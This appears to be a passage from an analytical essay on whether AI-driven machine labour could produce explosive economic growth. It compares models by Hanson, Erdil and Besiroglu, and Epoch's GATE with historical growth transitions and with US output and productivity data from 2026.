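Roodman suggests that this is a pause of about a century, based on earlier slowdowns that ended. The obvious example is the first millennium AD, if the population figures for it are right. Output did not quite double over that millennium in De Long's figures, but it doubled 2.4 times between 1970 and 2019. If progress depends on how much the economy has grown rather than how many years have passed, as continuous acceleration implies, the present pause is by far the longer one.

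Garfinkel suggests that the halt can be explained simply as the end of the Industrial Revolution. In this view, a one-off change raised growth and spread around the world, and then growth levelled off. The population curves of Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues fit this quite well, with roughly constant growth from 1100 to 1680, an acceleration lasting less than three centuries, and then a slowdown. They also found accelerating growth in two much earlier periods, which fits less well. But they combined and smoothed estimates from many compilers before calculating growth rates, so the early results may be due in good part to the method.

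Hanson and Garfinkel both allow for a constant growth rate after industrialisation, so the next few decades of ordinary growth would not help much in choosing between them. Their disagreement about the past depends on growth before 1700, and better regional population estimates are most likely to settle it.

Growth at the frontier could be more informative. If income per person there keeps rising by 2% a year after research has stopped expanding, that would count against Jones's explanation and make a steady mode more likely. If growth fades, that would support his model. American income per person has grown by an average of 1.4% a year since 2000, which points towards fading, but that period includes a financial crisis and a pandemic, and American research was still expanding. A pause is the hardest of the three possibilities to test, because a century-long pause that began in the 1960s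 would last until the 2060s.

The quickest test of whether a shortage of researchers stopped the acceleration would be a large increase in research without a matching rise in population. If the ideas feedback holds, growth at the frontier should then speed up, after a delay while people put the new ideas to use. If research effort multiplied again and growth still stayed near 2%, a shortage of researchers would be a very unlikely explanation.

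## How a machine workforce would compare with past transitions

Machines that could do research and most other human work would bring about such an increase. An economy could use its output to buy more machine workers, without the roughly twenty years it takes to raise and train a person. More output would again lead to more workers, restoring the feedback that ended when birth rates fell.

Economists disagree about how much AI would speed up growth. Some forecast an effect too small to notice in yearly figures, while in some models world output doubles in under three years. Much of the gap depends on whether the forecaster treats AI as a useful tool or a new workforce.

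### Labour that an economy can build

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use a standard formula for output:

output = A · K^0.3 · L^0.7

K is equipment, L is the number of workers and A is the level of technology. Suppose an economy starts with 100 units of equipment, 100 workers and an output of 100. It invests a fifth of its output each year, technology never improves and nothing wears out.

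If the economy can invest only in equipment, the first 20 units raise output by 5.6%. Each worker then has more equipment to look after, so the next 20 units add less. If the economy can also build workers, at the same price as equipment, it can instead add 10 of each. Output then rises by 10%, and by 10% again the next year, because each worker still has as much equipment as before.

| Year | Output, fixed workforce | Growth over the next year | Output, workforce it can build | Growth over the next year |
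|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 5.6% | 100 | 10% |
| 10 | 145 | 2.5% | 259 | 10% |
| 20 | 176 | 1.6% | 673 | 10% |
| 30 | 202 | 1.1% | 1,745 | 10% |

With a fixed workforce, output takes about 29 years to double and another 145 to double again. If the economy can build machine workers, output doubles every 7.3 years, even if those machines are no cleverer than people.

The growth rate depends on what a machine worker costs. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that about $15,000 of computer hardware could match the processing power of a human brain. If AI software were as efficient as the brain, and each of these machines could do an average American worker's job, an economy that invested a fifth of its output would grow by 30% a year. In their equations, raising the cost to $150,000 per machine reduces growth to about 6%.

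The $15,000 covers computing but not a robot body, which many jobs would need. The calculation also treats depreciation as small. If the machines and other equipment lost a tenth of their value each year, growth would be about 20% instead of 30%.

Machine workers could also do research. According to Bloom and colleagues' figures, each doubling of research eventually improves technology by about 25%. If doubling equipment and workers doubles output, doubling research as well multiplies output by about 2.5. The economy then has more than twice as much to invest, and growth accelerates. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth accelerates as long as doubling equipment and workers raises output by more than about 60%.

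*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also models how research in one field helps research in others. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors led to infinite output within six years. As with Roodman's date of 2047, the equations must fail before then, but the simulation suggests that acceleration could begin while people still did most of the work outside software.

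### Hanson's model of machine intelligence

Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* more cautiously assumes that technology and computer prices improve at fixed rates, however large the economy becomes, so growth can't accelerate without limit. In the model, machine workers cost too much to build at first. Once computers are cheap enough for a machine worker to be worth its price, investors can expand the workforce as fast as they like.

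Steady growth in the model is

growth = (a + h · n + m · p) / (1 − k − m)

Here a is the growth rate of general technology, n is population growth and p is how fast computer prices fall. The weights h, m and k measure how much human labour, computers and other capital contribute to output. Hanson set a at 1%, n at 1.5% and k at 0.5. He assumed that computer prices halve every two years, which makes p about 35%.

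| Case | Human labour, h | Computers, m | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before machine workers | 0.25 | 0.02 | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Machines do all the work | 0 | 0.27 | 45% | 18 months |
| Some jobs stay human | 0.05 | 0.22 | 31% | 27 months |

These are continuous rates, and 45% on that basis means that output rises by about 57% over a year.

Hanson called his assumptions conservative, which is true of his assumption that technology improves at a fixed rate. When he let technology improve with experience instead, reducing the weight on human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, steady growth was no longer possible and the growth rate kept rising.

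But his main result depends heavily on falling computer prices. If prices stayed constant after machines took over all the work, the formula would give growth of only 4.3%, the same as in the first row. Erdil and Besiroglu get explosive growth without falling prices because they assume that doubling equipment and workers doubles output. In Hanson's model, doubling every input raises output by only about 70%. The two models therefore predict fast growth for different reasons, and possibly neither would predict it for an economy with expensive machines and scarce resources.

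### Where the 30% threshold comes from

The threshold in Davidson's report for Coefficient Giving is 30% growth a year, about ten times the present rate. In Roodman's data, growth first passed 0.03% around 5000 BC, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, so 30% would be the next tenfold step. Erdil and Besiroglu also required output to exceed its previous peak by 30%, which excludes a quick recovery from a disaster.

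The 30% threshold is a convenient round number. Growth of 25% a year would be nearly as disruptive, doubling output every 3.1 years instead of every 2.6.

Davidson's case for explosive growth draws on both ancient history and models that economists designed to explain the steady growth of the past century. It is still an extrapolation, because nobody has observed an economy in which capital could replace workers.

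Economists who forecast growth to 2100 did not expect such an acceleration. In the survey Davidson used, every expert thought it 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average. The survey gave them growth rates for 1900 to 2000 but no information about earlier accelerations or advanced AI, and they rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10. Their answers are good evidence of what economists expect by default, but weaker evidence of how fast an economy with machine workers would grow.

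According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Davidson tentatively put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30%, given sufficiently advanced AI. After considering nine counterarguments, Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth at "about even". Both figures are personal judgements, and Erdil and Besiroglu warned against much confidence in theirs.

### How much the remaining human tasks slow growth

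Machines would probably take over some tasks long before others. If the tasks are complements, so that each is more useful when the others are done well, the tasks left to people could hold back the whole economy. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol.

GATE, a model that the research group Epoch AI released in March 2025, includes this effect. A parameter, ρ, sets how hard it is for more of one task to make up for less of another, and its default value is −0.65. A simplified version shows how the limit works. Suppose machines do a share f of all tasks in unlimited quantity, and every human worker moves to the remaining tasks. Output can then rise by a factor of at most

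(1 − f)^(1/ρ − 1) = (1 − f)^(−2.54)

| Share of tasks automated | Largest rise in output | Average growth if that takes ten years | Largest rise if workers can't change tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5-fold | 9% | 1.7-fold |
| 50% | 5.8-fold | 19% | 2.9-fold |
| 70% | 21-fold | 36% | 6.4-fold |
| 90% | 350-fold | 79% | 35-fold |

Bottlenecks of this strength set a firm but high limit at each stage of automation. The speed of automation matters as much as its extent. Automating half of all tasks over ten years could support growth of 19% a year, while automating them over fifty years would support less than 4%.

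The full GATE model also includes investment in chips and improvements in software. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) reported that growth could exceed 20% a year with only 30% of tasks automated, and 30% a year with 50 to 70% automated. In the simplified version, an economy growing 20% a year would reach the ceiling in the 30% row in about five years, so that growth could continue only if more tasks were automated.

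A more pessimistic version of the model combined three assumptions: investors were unsure how much work AI could ever automate, AI developers captured only part of the benefit of their research, and displaced workers could not move to other tasks. Growth was still 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated, and it became explosive around full automation.

These results show that moderate bottlenecks need not prevent very fast growth, but they are not good forecasts of when it will happen. The default version has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho considered extremely unlikely. It also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of its output, and they could not fully explain why actual investment was so much lower.

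It seems more likely that the GATE model leaves out something investors can see than that they are making an enormous mistake. *On Not Feeling the AGI* criticises GATE for omitting regulatory, legal and social friction. Potlogea and Ho also acknowledged that it leaves out the robots needed for manual work. However, it also leaves out general improvements in technology, which would raise growth.

### The forecasts as doubling times

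*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) compiles fourteen estimates of how much AI will add to growth. Twelve lie between 0.07 and 2.8 percentage points a year. The other two are 30% from GATE and 18% from a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which machines can do all work within twenty years. Cunningham lists these two as additions to growth, but both appear to be total growth rates.

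The lowest estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. He estimated that current AI could affect 20% of tasks in the United States and that automating 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks, would be profitable within ten years. With savings of 27% on the labour cost of each automated task, productivity would rise by at most 0.71% over the decade, or about 0.07% a year.

The table adds the smaller estimates to world growth of 3% a year. This is generous, because most cover only the United States or Europe, and some measure productivity rather than output. The last column shows how many times shorter the doubling time becomes.

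| Forecast or past change | Yearly growth | Doubling time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect from AI | 3% | 23.4 years | none |
| Acemoglu | 3.07% | 22.9 years | 1.02-fold |
| Goldman Sachs, 1.5 points added | 4.5% | 15.7 years | 1.5-fold |
| Highest of the twelve, 2.8 points added | 5.8% | 12.3 years | 1.9-fold |
| GATE, pessimistic version, 40% of tasks automated | 12% | 6.1 years | 4-fold |
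| Korinek and Suh | 18% | 4.2 years | 6-fold |
| Explosive growth | 30% | 2.6 years | 9-fold |
| Hanson's machine workforce | 57% | 1.5 years | 15-fold |
| 1500–1820 average to today | 0.32% to 3% | 215 to 23.4 years | 9-fold |
| Farming-era average to today | 0.05–0.08% to 3% | 900–1,500 to 23.4 years | 38- to 64-fold |
| Foraging to farming | disputed | disputed | from none to 250-fold |

Growth of 30% a year would be about as large a speedup over today's rate as today's rate is over that of the three centuries before industry. Compared with the average for the whole farming era, industry sped up growth far more. For AI to speed up growth by that much, output would have to double every four to seven months. The historical record makes 30% look less strange but doesn't make it likely, because the size of past jumps has no known connection with what machines can do.

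The low and high forecasts are also about different technologies. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI researchers tend to expect systems that can do almost any intellectual task, while most economists don't. The low estimates consider only models of roughly GPT-4's generation. Acemoglu's figure could be right about those systems and still be of little use for predicting the effects of a machine workforce.

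"Industrial revolution" can mean very different growth rates in such forecasts. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, projected growth using a model of the economy and climate. In 2100, income per person grows by 1.8% a year without AI, 2.1% if AI's effect resembles that of earlier information technology, and 4.1% if it resembles an industrial revolution. At those rates, income per person doubles in 39, 33 and 17 years respectively.

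In that stronger case, growth would speed up by a factor of just over two, about as much as income growth did from 1820–1870 to 1870–1913. That is comparable to one stage of the Industrial Revolution rather than the whole transition from farming to industry.

The pace of the transition might be easier to compare than its size. The Industrial Revolution took between about half and all of the economy's previous doubling time. The same proportion of today's 23-year doubling time would give a transition of 12 to 23 years. One case is very weak evidence for that rule, and computers spread under different conditions from steam engines.

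### Whether history carries over

The modern record contains its own evidence against an AI explosion, because people have been automating work for two centuries without one. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* presents a model by the economist Joseph Zeira in which income per person grows at a rate of

g / (1 − α)

where g is the growth rate of technology and α is capital's share of income, which rises as machines take over more tasks. With g at 1.3%, growth is 2% when α is one-third, 2.6% when it is a half and 13% when it is 0.9. Past automation should therefore have raised both growth and capital's share. Instead, both stayed roughly steady.

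Hanson replied in IEEE Spectrum that automation so far has mostly made the remaining human work more valuable. He compared tasks to a landscape and machine abilities to a rising sea, which for a long time covers only the shore. If many human jobs need similar abilities, they form a wide plateau, and a small further rise could flood nearly all of it. This is a plausible reason why past automation may be a poor guide to the future, but he offered no measurement of the abilities that jobs require.

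*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) argues mathematically that runaway growth is possible even if machines and people depend on each other at any given stage of automation, as long as more capital and data keep moving the boundary between machine and human work.

Hanson had earlier argued the sceptical side himself in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998), pointing out that production also needs land, raw materials, energy, transport and official approval. He thought even free electricity generation would have a minor effect at first, because most of what consumers pay is for transporting the electricity. To speed up the whole economy, a technology would have to improve nearly every kind of investment. He later singled out human labour as the one input broad enough to have that effect, since wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries.

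That addresses the objection that AI is only one industry, but not the one about physical inputs. If energy use also grew by 30% a year, the world would need almost fourteen times as much energy within a decade. Climate damage also cancels about a quarter of AI's economic gains in Ye and colleagues' stronger case with weak climate policy.

Erdil and Besiroglu replied that sceptics rarely calculate how much growth such limits would allow. This is a fair challenge, because a limit at ten times today's output would rule out endless acceleration but leave room for more than three rapid doublings. But the limit could also apply to how fast people can build power stations and mines, in which case growth might never reach 30%.

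Slow adoption may be the best reason to expect a long delay. Electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity noticeably, according to the studies Cunningham compiled. Erdil and Besiroglu found that investment delays of a few years only slightly reduced growth in their model, but a delay in building machines is different from a firm's reluctance to reorganise around them. They also thought that holding back AI through regulation would require lasting worldwide cooperation, since limits in only some countries would lower world growth without stopping it elsewhere.

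Official statistics might also miss some of the benefit. If AI gives someone free medical advice that used to cost $100, measured output can fall even though the person is no worse off. Thirteen of Cunningham's fourteen forecasts don't discuss what consumers gain beyond the price they pay. De Long's allowance for new goods shows how much this can matter over two centuries. But these unmeasured gains are unlikely to hide explosive growth, because an economy that built a vast machine workforce would also produce far more things that people pay for.

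### A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

In the 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano proposed a way to describe how suddenly AI might change the economy. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles, and fast otherwise.

A doubling in four years is "slow" only in relative terms. It means growing by an average of 19% a year, about twice Japan's rate at its fastest. At the 3.5% growth of 2025, world output would rise by only 15% in four years.

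Christiano thought a slow takeoff more likely because before anyone builds AI that can double output in a year, someone will probably build slightly worse AI, which should already be extremely valuable. The opposing view is that AI might have little economic effect until it passes some critical level, after which its effect would be sudden. Hanson's plateau gives one reason this could happen, although he did not expect a single machine to suddenly get far ahead of the rest of the world.

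Smooth acceleration normally passes the test because a four-year doubling finishes before a one-year doubling starts. With B at 1 in the growth equation, for example, doublings of 16 and 8 years are followed by doublings of 4, 2 and 1 years. Smooth acceleration passes as long as B is no more than 2, which is well above the published estimates of B for past growth.

The Industrial Revolution also passes if the times are scaled up. The 215-year doubling of world output after 1500 ended long before the first doubling that took a quarter as long. A new growth mode might not pass. In one of Hanson's scenarios, output starts to double every year within three years after growth visibly changes. If the growth rate rose by a constant factor each year, output would have grown by only about two-thirds in the four years before the first one-year doubling began.

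Anyone can check the test against published figures, but total output could lag behind what AI can do. A company might use its best systems for research before selling their work, or governments might restrict them. A four-year doubling would also take four years to confirm after growth took off, although a single year of growth near 19% would already be unlike anything in the record.

### Growth figures in late 2026

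The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Quarterly growth varies a lot, and has been as low as 0.1% since the start of 2025 (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). Forecasts reported by Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"*, pointed to a slowdown to 2.9% in the fourth quarter.

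Productivity, or output per hour of work, is a better measure of whether machines are adding to the workforce. The table uses the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) and the average output growth given in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026).

| US measure | Yearly growth | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Output, third quarter of 2026 | 4.3% | 16 years |
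| Output, average since 1947 | 3.1% | 23 years |
| Output per hour, year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% | 29 years |
| Output per hour, since late 2019 | 2.3% | 30 years |
| Output per hour, 2007–2019 | 1.5% | 47 years |
| Output per hour, since 1947 | 2.2% | 32 years |

US productivity is growing clearly faster than in the 2010s but only slightly faster than its long-run average. It rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, while hours worked did not change. Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, noted that rising productivity could explain why employers added few jobs despite strong economic growth, but that quarterly figures are volatile. Economists still expected most of the gains from AI to come later.

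AI's clearest effect so far is on investment. Spending on information-processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter, according to first estimates reported in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026). Building a data centre adds to output whether or not the AI it runs replaces any workers. Because much of the equipment was imported, Econbrowser judged the net contribution to American growth more modest.

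Baker (2026) argued in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that AI was drawing workers and materials away from other projects. Construction of business buildings other than data centres had been falling since the start of 2025.

This is equally consistent with the early stage of a machine workforce and with an investment boom that later disappoints. It does not look like a machine workforce that is already speeding up total growth.

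### What would change before total output

If machines began to replace workers on a large scale, labour's share of income should fall. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) finds this in a wide range of models in which machines can do all production. In the third quarter of 2026, American workers received 52.7% of business output outside farming, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. This is consistent with the models, but the share also falls when profits rise for other reasons. A continued fall, together with fast productivity growth, would be much stronger evidence that machines were replacing workers.

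Investment should change early too. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), savings shift towards machine labour as automation advances. Current AI spending is large by ordinary standards but far below the quarter of world output that it reaches in the GATE model.

Interest rates would probably also rise, because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save. In Hanson's 1998 model, investors demand a return of about 3% plus the growth rate of consumption per person. If they expected consumption per person to grow by 30% a year, they would demand about 33%. The yield on ten-year US government bonds rose by roughly one percentage point in the year to October 2026. Most observers attributed the bulk of the rise to AI spending, according to Baker, who was not sure they were right. A rise this small shows that investors do not expect explosive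 growth within the life of those bonds.

The price of machine labour is another early sign, and so far it is mixed. Hanson's model requires computers to keep getting cheaper, but Baker reported that prices for computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter. A chip shortage is probably the reason. Better software can still lower the cost of a task while hardware gets more expensive, so the most useful figure would be the full cost of having a machine do a typical job, including human checking.

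Fast growth would first appear in a small part of the economy, as it did in Britain. A sector with 1% of world output that doubled every year would at first raise world growth only from 3% to about 4%. If it kept doubling, world growth would be about 15% four years later. So if a machine workforce grew this fast, world growth would change only a few years after the first clear signs in one sector.
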